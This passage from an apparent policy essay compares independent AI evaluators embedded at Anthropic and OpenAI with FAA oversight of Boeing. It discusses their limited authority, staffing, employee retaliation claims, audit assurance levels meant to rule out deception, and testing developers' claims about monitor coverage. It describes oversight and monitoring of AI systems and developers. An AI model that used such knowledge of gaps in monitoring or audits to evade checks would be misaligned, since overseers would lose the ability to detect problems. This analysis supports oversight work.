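| Authority | Can approve some of Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf | Can't approve or refuse a model |
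| Who can act on a problem | The FAA, which can refuse certification | Anthropic |
| What the public sees | Little of the daily work | METR's published assessments |
| Size | About 1,500 people | Six, according to an outside security specialist |

METR's staff don't depend on Anthropic for promotion, so they avoid the most obvious source of pressure on Boeing's engineers. But Anthropic invited them and could end the arrangement. Anthropic can also release a model without METR's agreement, whereas Boeing needed a certificate from the FAA.

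The size of the team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people will struggle just to read the internal documents, let alone design their own tests. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks have whole teams of examiners. Carpenter and Ezell say US government agencies have more than 60,000 bank examiners. Six people could still find serious problems, but a lack of findings in the parts they had no time to check would not show that those parts were free of problems.

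OpenAI's arrangement seems more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to tell them where to look. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. Boeing's delegated staff worried about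 their own careers, but at an AI company the risk may fall on the employees whom evaluators need to question rather than on the evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes a more formal system with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as the next goal for leading developers. Auditors would then have more access to confidential information and would review the whole company instead of a single model.

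They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. This would work well with a conditional release, because any major update would restart the relevant part of the study.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research suggests that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and publish the results. For example, a developer might claim that its monitors cover every use of a model inside the company, which a single unmonitored use would disprove. A test of such a claim could serve as the named confirming study if the developer commits to the claim before it knows the results.

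How auditors should be paid remains unsettled. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they can look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a public record of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a separate body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. These measures would make an auditor's verdict more trustworthy, but a developer could still release a model that the auditor had rejected. Only a law, or a contract that the developer couldn't cancel on its own, would give the auditor anything like the FAA's power to refuse a certificate.
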